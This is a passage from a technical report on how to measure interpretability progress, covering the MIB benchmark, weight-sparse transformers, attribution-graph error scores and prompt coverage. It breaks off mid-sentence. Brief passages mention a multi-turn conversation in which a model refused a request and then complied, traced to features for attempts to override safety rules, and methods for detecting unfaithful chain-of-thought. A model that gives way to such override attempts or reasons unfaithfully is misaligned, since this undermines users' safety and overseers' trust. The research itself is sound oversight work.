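The second track tests whether a method can locate a particular intermediate quantity in a model's activations. When a model adds two-digit numbers, for instance, one such quantity is whether the units digits produce a carry. Suppose a method proposes that certain features store the carry. The tester runs the model on 12 + 25, which has no carry, but replaces those features' values with their values from a run on 17 + 25, which has one. If the method is right, the model should answer 47 instead of 37.

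Distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns the relevant directions from examples of such swaps, performed best on this track. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons, the raw numbers in the activation. DAS was trained on the quantity in question, so its lead over sparse autoencoders is not surprising. The tie with neurons is a more serious problem for sparse autoencoders, because the main reason to train one is that its features should match meaningful quantities better than neurons do.

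Mueller and colleagues conclude that the field has made real progress, since MIB separates better methods from worse ones. A 2025 research competition used the same benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the leaderboard remains open to new entries. That makes MIB one of the few places where a team can set a numerical target for circuits and outsiders will compute the score in the same way. A high position would show that a method finds the right components, but not that anyone can explain what those components do.

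### Models trained to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary models are often too large or tangled to read. To get simpler circuits, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights (the numerical parameters that connect components) to be exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

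Their metric follows Leo Gao's definition of progress in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which holds faithfulness fixed and measures size. The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. The main measure is the geometric mean of the circuits' connection counts across the 20 tasks. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

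The team then spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that extra text would dilute this average and cause errors, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Adding text also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting these failures is better evidence of understanding than the connection count, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call only a proxy for interpretability. They also say that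 full confidence in their circuits' faithfulness would require some form of causal scrubbing.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team does not expect them ever to match frontier models. The team has begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones and learning translations between their activations, so that a circuit in one can guide interventions in the other. The first results, on two simple tasks, are preliminary.

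*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a successor to this work, counts weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The choice of denominator matters because a weight of zero is trivially easy to explain. In a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, a score that included them would be 99.9 per cent even if no non-zero weight had been explained.

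### How much of the whole model circuits explain

All these scores are for behaviours that researchers chose, often because the behaviours looked tractable. A circuit that recovers 87 per cent of performance on 15 sentence templates may account for a negligible share of what GPT-2 does. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate between researchers, sets out this criticism and several replies.

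The critics' main example is the induction head, a component that continues repeated text. The participants estimate that replacing these heads with a program that does only that would recover just 10 to 20 per cent of the loss added by replacing them with their average output. Their best counterexample was a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words. The explanation of this head recovered 77 per cent on ordinary text, but a more specific version recovered only 30 to 40 per cent.

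One critic argued that even 90 per cent would be far too low for a large model, and wanted about 99 per cent, because most of the loss that a model avoids comes from easy things such as basic grammar, which much weaker models also learn. Suppose that guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 7.0, a strong model 2.0 and its predecessor 2.1. An explanation that recovers 98 per cent of the strong model's advantage over guessing has a loss of 2.1, the same as the predecessor. It could have missed everything that makes the newer model more capable and perhaps more dangerous. The critic accepted that the explanation might cover some of what is new, but nobody could tell from the percentage whether it did.

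A defender of the field replied that much of the safety-relevant difference between two generations of models comes from a few crucial places where only the newer model is right, not from small improvements everywhere. The defender also suspected that some of the performance is missing because ablation puts the model in a state it never normally enters, not because of a hidden mechanism. The critic saw no reason to assume this. Retraining the rest of the model around the explanation might help settle the point, though the defender expected difficulties with that too.

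They disagreed less about what partial explanations are good for. The defender thought that knowing the gist of a mechanism can be useful, and that finding any clear structure was encouraging because models could have turned out to be incomprehensible. But the defender was pessimistic about proving a model safe by listing all its features, which might require an explanation that is something like 99.9 per cent complete.

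One target proposed in the debate avoids the problem of easy performance. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is vastly better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. The goal would be to close 80 per cent of the performance gap between them. Knowledge of grammar would not count towards this target, because the small model already has it.

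## Measuring the error of a replacement model in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs let researchers reuse one set of transcoders instead of searching for a new circuit for each behaviour they want to explain. Once a team has trained the transcoders for a model, software can draw a graph for any prompt. But transcoders reproduce the model's layers imperfectly, so part of the influence in every graph comes from no known feature. Researchers usually measure a graph's quality by the size of that part.

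### How a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described the version of this method that several other groups have since rebuilt. It uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Features in an ordinary, per-layer transcoder help to predict the output of one MLP, whereas a CLT feature contributes to the predicted outputs of its own layer's MLP and every later one:

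strengths at layer *n* = threshold(encoder *n* × activation entering MLP *n*)

predicted output of MLP *n* = sum over layers *m* up to *n* of (decoder from *m* to *n* × strengths at layer *m*)

The threshold sets weak strengths to zero. A model with three layers needs six decoders, because features in the first layer write to three MLP outputs, those in the second to two and those in the third to one. A model with 36 layers needs 666, so CLTs take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features takes about 210 hours on one high-end processor for the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has 2 billion parameters, and that one with 5 million features takes about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

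In return, the CLT's graphs are shorter. Models often repeat and strengthen the same information over several layers, and per-layer transcoders give each repetition its own feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed these into features in layer 1.

The replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output and runs attention as usual. Errors in one layer feed into the next, so the replacement can differ greatly from the original by the last layer. The simplest test is whether the two models choose the same next token. Anthropic's largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts.

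That figure depends on the choice of prompts. The team sampled them from a public text collection and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly, but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The original was right on every prompt, and its replacement was right on half of them. The two would probably agree more often on unfiltered text, which contains many easy tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time on that study's own prompts. Those prompts may have been easier, so the higher figure does not show that this replacement is better than Anthropic's. A replacement can also choose the right token for reasons nobody has worked out, so neither percentage measures the share of prompts that researchers can explain.

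### Why the local version always matches

To study one prompt, researchers build a local replacement model, which gives exactly the same output as the original. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who adapted the method to image generators, set out the three substitutions involved:

1. Each normalisation step, which rescales an activation, divides by the number recorded when the original model ran on this prompt.
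2. Each attention part reuses its recorded pattern, meaning how much each position drew from every other position.
3. Each MLP gives way to its transcoder's prediction plus a recorded correction, equal to the true output minus the prediction.

If an MLP's true output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, a correction of 2 makes up the difference. The attribution graph represents this correction as an error node, with one for each layer and token position. Error nodes influence other nodes, but they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them.

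The corrections guarantee the match, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is good. The local model would match just as well with a transcoder that always predicted zero, because the error nodes would supply the whole output of every MLP. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the match also holds for only one input, because the corrections are specific to that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to an approximation of a curve at one point, which agrees with the curve there but can differ from it elsewhere.

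Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation makes the total input to each feature, before the threshold, an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The arrows in the graph represent these contributions, but the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. When a model continues the repeated text "A B C A B" with C, for example, the graph shows that the earlier C led to the new one, but not why the model attended to it. The scores described next do not count this omission as an error.

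### From a graph to two scores

The weight of an arrow is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. To compare arrows, researchers divide the absolute value of each weight by the sum of the absolute values entering the same node. If a feature receives +3 from one feature, −1 from another and +1 from an error node, their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

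These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. A contains the influence of one node on another in a single step. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence over two steps, and so on. The indirect influence matrix adds up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entry of B for a source and the output is the source's total influence on the output through all routes.

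Consider an invented graph with one token, two features and one output:

| Receiving node | From the token | From f1 | From f2 | From error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| f2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 |
| Output | – | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error node. Three routes qualify:

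token → f1 → output: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

token → f2 → output: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

token → f1 → f2 → output: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

replacement score = 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.66

The remaining 0.34 starts at error nodes.

The completeness score looks at each node separately. It takes the share of the node's input that does not come from error nodes, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1. The weight of f2 is 0.6, and so is that of f1, which has 0.3 directly and another 0.3 through f2:

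completeness score = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.85

The token and the error nodes have no inputs, so they do not enter the average.

The replacement score is more sensitive than completeness to the length of the graph. In a chain where every node gets 90 per cent of its input from the node before it and the rest from an error node, completeness is 0.9 whatever the length, but the replacement score is 0.73 after three steps and 0.35 after ten.

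This probably explains most of the difference between Anthropic's two kinds of transcoder. For one example prompt on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

| Transcoder (10 million features) | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

At each step, the CLT left almost as much to error nodes as the per-layer transcoders did, but its paths were shorter. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives 0.60 for the CLT and 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders, close to the replacement scores in the table. This is only a rough check, because the lengths and scores come from different prompts. It suggests that a team can raise its replacement score considerably by shortening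 paths, even if features account for each step only slightly better.

### Reconstruction error and the cost of pruning

Anthropic's 10-million-feature CLT for the 18-layer model left about 11.5 per cent of the MLP outputs unexplained, with an average of 88 active features per token (L0). The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and left 21.7 per cent unexplained, with an L0 of 235. Haiku's CLT thus had nearly twice the error, despite having more features in total and more active per token.

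Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so researchers prune it before reading it. They rank nodes by their influence on the output and by default keep the smallest set that accounts for about 80 per cent of that influence. They then prune the remaining arrows, keeping about 98 per cent of the influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of 500.

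To score a pruned graph, researchers count the removed nodes as errors. Removing f2 from the invented graph lowers its replacement score from 0.66 to 0.24 and its completeness from 0.85 to 0.42. Real graphs have many unimportant nodes, so they lose less at first. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt to four different sizes:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
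|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to study than one with 236, but over 40 per cent of the smaller graph's weighted input comes from errors or removed features. A team that reports the score of the full graph but explains the pruned one therefore overstates how much it has explained. The simplified diagrams in papers leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs because they omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a mathematics problem.

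The score also depends on how removed nodes are counted. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) combine a removed node's contribution with that of the error node at the same layer and position before taking the absolute value. If the removed contribution is +2 and the existing error is −2, they cancel, and neither lowers the score.

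They also found that pruning works best with a less sparse dictionary. For a given final size, the best graphs came from transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the researchers wanted to keep. A target that limits the number of active features during training could therefore rule out the best small graphs. If the graph is meant for people to read, the limit should apply to the pruned graph.

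### Results on open models

In 2026, researchers published scores for several models that outsiders can download. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released software for training CLTs and tested it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. ByteDance's comparison of four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, by Zhuo and colleagues, scored all of them on the same 100 prompts. The table sets these results beside Anthropic's CLT for the 18-layer model, whose two graph scores come from a single prompt:

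| Model and CLT | L0 | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer model | 88 | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | under 100 on Llama | 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
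| Qwen3-8B-Base, Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Anthropic's CLT has the lowest reconstruction error in the table but also the lowest completeness score. This is less surprising given that the rows do not measure the same thing, partly because the prompts differ. Zhuo and colleagues used a filter modelled on Anthropic's, keeping a prompt only if Qwen predicted the next token correctly with a probability below about 82 per cent, and if that token was rare and had not already appeared in the prompt. Scores on prompts where the next token is common or repeated would not be comparable with these.

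*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) calculated both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using graphs built from sparse autoencoders. Both scores rose with conversation length, so a team could improve its average scores by testing on longer conversations, without changing its dictionary.

The number of active features also affects the replacement score. On Qwen, the JumpReLU CLT had the worst reconstruction error of the four but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its 452 active features, which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. Studies also differ in which output they trace influence to. Zhuo and colleagues use the single most likely token, whereas Ameisen and colleagues average over several likely tokens, weighted by probability.

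Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Cross-Layer TopK and Per-Layer TopK used the same model, prompts, dictionary size and L0, so Cross-Layer TopK's higher replacement score (0.617, compared with 0.577) is good evidence that choosing features across all layers helped. The gap between 0.617 on Qwen3-8B-Base and about 0.8 on two much smaller models is not reliable evidence of which method is better.

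### When the measures disagree

Lindsey and colleagues found on GPT-2 that, within one type of transcoder, lower reconstruction error usually comes with a higher replacement score. The relationship shifted when they added a skip connection, a direct linear route from an MLP's input to its predicted output. This reduced the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. The skip connection can lower reconstruction error by carrying anything that helps the prediction, including mistakes inherited from earlier layers, but the replacement score counts only what comes from earlier features.

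They also tried training transcoders to match the model's predictions directly. They measured the difference between the replacement model's predictions and the original's with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability. This training reduced the divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 and barely changed the reconstruction error. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning error nodes had more influence in the graphs.

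Training directly on the replacement score has not solved this problem. Draye and colleagues found the results unstable and noisy, and continued to minimise reconstruction error as a proxy. Ameisen and colleagues use the graph scores to compare dictionaries and to identify prompts that the method handles badly, but say they do not regard the scores as fundamental quantities to optimise.

Neurons are a demanding baseline for these measures because they need no dictionary. In Anthropic's tests, transcoders clearly beat neurons when weakly active neurons were set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests a stronger neuron baseline, which keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and corrects the output with a single trained linear map. Across several models, the resulting replacement models had a lower KL divergence than those built from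 transcoders, although their reconstruction error was much higher. This suggests that transcoders use some of their capacity to capture variation in the activations that hardly affects the model's predictions.

With 10 to 100 active features per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A team that reports a higher replacement score should therefore also report the score for neurons on the same prompts, with as many neurons active per token as features.

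### Whether the replacement works like the original

If a transcoder had no reconstruction error, error nodes would have no influence and both scores would be 1. The transcoder could still compute its outputs in a different way than the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a hand-wired network that receives four true-or-false inputs, *a* to *d*. The first layer computes whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*. The second layer computes whether both pairs differ.

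A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Ablating the second-layer neuron in the real network destroys the answer, so the CLT left out an essential step. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar toy problem, in which a transcoder imitates a network that computes absolute values, but the transcoder's mechanism can differ from the network's.

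The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoders. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers therefore incurs a penalty of 2, the square root of 4, whereas four separate features that each write to one layer incur a total penalty of 4. Under TopK, additional decoders incur no penalty. Training therefore often favors having an early feature write a later result in advance over representing the steps in between.

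One reader of the post asked whether this matters if the shortcut always gives the right answer, and another asked to see the CLT fail on inputs outside the original 16. Lange replied that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original model solved the task. The second reader's request is also important for setting a safety target, because a wrong account of the mechanism does most harm when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

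The evidence from language models is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 and found that its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Comparably trained per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it built up steadily across layers.

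The two kinds of graph can also suggest different explanations. When Gemma completed a well-known software licence with the word "sell", the per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "selling", and doing so had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The CLT graph contained no such features and made the answer look purely memorised. The intervention supports the per-layer explanation, but Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right, since nobody knows the true computation.

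In a preliminary result from two cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the model. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not match the model's own computation. If so, some of the gain in replacement score from shorter paths comes from leaving out steps the model actually performs.

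### Testing the graph by intervention

To check a mechanism, researchers change a feature's strength in the original model and see whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph had one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. The new last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 that would match 6 + 6. The test supported the separation into two pathways more than any exact account of the arithmetic.

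In a broader test, the team ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72. Perfect agreement would give 1, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which effects would be large.

Part of that agreement was almost guaranteed because the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, and under that condition the direct effect of one feature on another nearly has to match the graph. The informative part of the test is whether effects continue through further features as predicted. The case studies were also easier to pass because the researchers usually changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the most effect. They often set features to the negative of their normal strength, because setting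 them to zero had too little effect.

A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The team made the same small change in both and measured how activations shifted in later layers. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The squared size of the difference between them was about 0.4 times the squared size of the original model's shift. The differences grew substantially from layer to layer, so predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

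Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation partly causes the errors in the size of the effects. Prediction accuracy did not follow the graph scores. Larger dictionaries had better replacement and completeness scores, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. CLTs and per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about equally well, despite the large difference in their replacement scores.

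A target for attribution graphs therefore needs a separate threshold for interventions. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a team could promise to raise the average replacement score from 0.617 to 0.70 on the same 100 prompts, with 360 active features per token. The new dictionary would also have to predict, more accurately than the current CLT, the effects of ablating randomly chosen features five layers later, with attention free to change. A dictionary that improved its score by skipping steps in the model's computation would be more likely to fail this intervention test.

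## Estimating the share of prompts that attribution graphs explain

Many attribution graphs do not explain how the model chose its answer. Anyone who plans to rely on the method therefore needs to know its prompt coverage, the share of prompts it explains satisfactorily.

The best-known estimate comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried".

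### What the one-quarter figure measures

The figure is the researchers' informal impression of their own work, and they say it is difficult to quantify precisely. They give no count of successes and attempts, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

The estimate also has no sampling frame, meaning a list or rule that defines which prompts could have been chosen. Suppose graphs explain 45 per cent of two-step factual questions and 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. A team that tries equal numbers of each will report 25 per cent. If four-fifths of its prompts are factual questions, it will report 37 per cent using the same method.

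There is also no written criterion for "satisfying insight". When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. One reader might consider this an explanation, while another might first want to know how much each path matters. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A criterion must also cover cases where there may be nothing to find. The team found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems it studied. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

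Finally, the people who judged the graphs had also developed the method and chosen the prompts. They labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions, which removes one source of bias. But they did not preregister their hypotheses or run a blind comparison of the graphs with another method.

### Prompts on which the graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues give examples of prompts that the method fails to explain. Many involve attention, because the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that the second "Sally" came from the first. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945 but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

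Attribution graphs can also fail on unusual text. The team asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Graphs can also omit the decisive feature when it is inactive, because they normally include only active features. Haiku's "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. The team found these features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this method works only when researchers already suspect what to compare.

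Other graphs contain the relevant features but are too complicated to read. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, partly because dictionaries split concepts into narrow features. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Researchers therefore group features with similar meanings and roles into supernodes. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours, though checking it can take longer.

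### Explaining attention

Four months after publishing the one-quarter estimate, Anthropic researchers addressed the attention problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced query-key attributions. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current token and compares it with a list called a key at each earlier token. A better match makes the head attend more to that token. The head calculates both lists from activations, and a sparse dictionary can write each activation as a sum of features plus an error. Multiplying out the two sums divides the match into contributions from pairs of features:

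attention score = sum over pairs of (strength of query-side feature × strength of key-side feature × the head's weight for that pair) + terms for constants and errors

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads seemed to attend to any name and, more specifically, to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in selected heads, leaving those heads' other inputs unchanged, the model predicted common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. The model's answer changed when the researchers suppressed these features there and added them to another option.

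To track what each attention head carried, Kamath and colleagues built their graphs from sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. As a result, influence through the MLPs is no longer an exact sum, and the arrows may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the original prompt. The method also does not automatically show why a head attended to one token and ignored the alternatives. The case studies show that some of the prompts that had failed can now be explained, but they do not provide a new estimate of the share of prompts explained.

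Other groups have changed the replacement model or the original model. Neuronpedia now offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with interpretable nodes for attention, made with a method from the research team OpenMOSS. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that leaves GPT-2 with far fewer active attention links. This makes its indirect-object circuit much simpler, but the graph then explains the retrained model rather than the original GPT-2.

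### Automating the grouping

Automated grouping makes it practical to examine many more graphs. *ADAG* (2026) groups features that have similar causes and effects. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features based on written descriptions of them, which cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the language model's groups included one for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely.

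That 97 per cent is the success rate on a task whose intermediate step was known in advance. The same researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. A language model selected the 10 most promising for them to read, and they found 2 interesting. In one, the studied model continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and river features were active although the text had not mentioned water. This does not mean that coverage was 0.2 per cent, because nobody read the other 990 graphs and an ordinary mechanism can be well explained without being interesting.

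Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used a stricter test. They grouped features by their responses to several related prompts, then suppressed the groups for one answer and amplified those for another. If the groups were right, the model should switch to the second answer. It switched in 73 per cent of trials on state capitals, 78 per cent on authors of books, 42 per cent on company founders and 19 per cent on the first names of painters. All four tasks are two-step factual questions, so scores can vary widely even within a narrow class of prompts. The test was still generous, because a trial succeeded if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for an effective intervention strength.

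### Reasoning and agent transcripts

An attribution graph normally explains the choice of one token, but a reasoning model or an agent may write thousands. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of the written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens, producing a small graph for each sentence. Both use the graphs to check a model's reasoning, and such checks can work without a person understanding every step.

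*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* averages activations over each turn of a conversation before looking for features. In one 14-turn conversation, a model first refused a request, then complied and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph for this conversation had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million arrows, which pruning reduced to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 arrows. The researchers manually traced the nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to earlier features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. Tracing with features for individual tokens led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The result is encouraging for long transcripts, but it comes from a single conversation. Anthropic also experimented with attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

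In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring coverage. They examined the failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, including agent transcripts that averaged more than 12,000 tokens. For each failure, they asked why the model preferred its first wrong token to a better one. Their graphs trace influence between whole activations rather than features, so the results do not directly apply to transcoder graphs.

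Two raters sorted each case into one of three categories: explained by a map of which input tokens mattered, explained only with the help of a graph, or unexplained. The input map was enough for most cases on three benchmarks, but a substantial share of the mathematics failures remained unexplained. The raters at first agreed on only 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88 per cent of 34 coding cases. The one-quarter estimate could therefore have been very different with other raters.

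Tan and colleagues analysed a failure only if it met several conditions, one of which was that they could find a replacement token that put the model back on course. Only 17 per cent of the agent failures they collected qualified, so their method could have explained at most that share. Researchers who report coverage should count such exclusions in the denominator or state them beside the result.

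### Why a good average graph score is not enough

The average replacement score, which falls as error nodes gain influence, cannot replace human judgement in estimating coverage, because different sets of scores can have the same average. The best average that Zhuo and colleagues reported, about 0.62 over 100 prompts, could come from 25 prompts that score 0.90 and 75 that score 0.52, or from 100 prompts that all score 0.62. If researchers needed a score of at least 0.8 to follow the mechanism, coverage would be 25 per cent in the first case and zero in the second.

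A high score on a single prompt does not guarantee an explanation either. The Aunt Sally graph could score 1 and still omit the reason for attending to "Sally". In an addition problem, necessary but obvious features, such as those that make the model answer with a number, could carry 80 per cent of the influence, while the step that works out the correct number lies in the other 20 per cent.

Birardi and Paulo compared automatic and human grouping of features on the Dallas prompt. Their automatic method grouped 458 features and had a replacement score of 0.53, counting only influence through grouped features. A human annotator had grouped 21 features, with a score of 0.30. The researchers used each set to redirect questions about the other 49 states to "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human groups 38 times, so the much higher score brought almost no improvement in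 control over the answer.

### Turning coverage into a target

A team setting a target for coverage should first choose its prompts, for example by drawing conversations at random from a month's use of a named model and picking one token at random from each reply. If it leaves out tokens that the model predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, it should state that rule in advance. Any prompt that later proves too long or too strange for the software should count as a failure.

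The criterion should require a prediction that could turn out wrong. An analyst might have two hours to read the graph, name the features that decided the answer and predict the model's new answer after each of four specified interventions. At least three of the four predictions would have to be correct. For example, on the Dallas prompt, an analyst could predict that replacing the Texas features with California features will produce "Sacramento", as Lindsey and colleagues found. The team should fix the strength of each intervention beforehand. Merely changing the output is too easy a test, as Tan and colleagues showed by dislodging the wrong token in all 60 randomly selected failures after hiding an average of 1.7 input tokens.

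*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* shows how software can apply part of such a criterion. Its rule counts a feature as representing a planned word if it is active just before the model answers and either promotes that word directly or has that word in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. The researchers read only some graphs by hand, but they could use this rule to select features on every prompt and test them by ablation.

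Other people should run the interventions and score the predictions without knowing where they came from. Some predictions should come from analysts who saw only the prompt, since anyone who knows American geography could guess that Texas matters. Others should use random features, matched to the real ones in number and layer. In Birardi and Paulo's test on the 49 states, random features never redirected the answer to "Austin", while the most influential features, chosen without regard to meaning, did so 6 times.

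The last requirement is enough prompts. If a method explains 25 of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its coverage runs from about 17 to 34 per cent. A new method that explains 35 of another 100 may be no better, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 25 to 35 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the team needs roughly:

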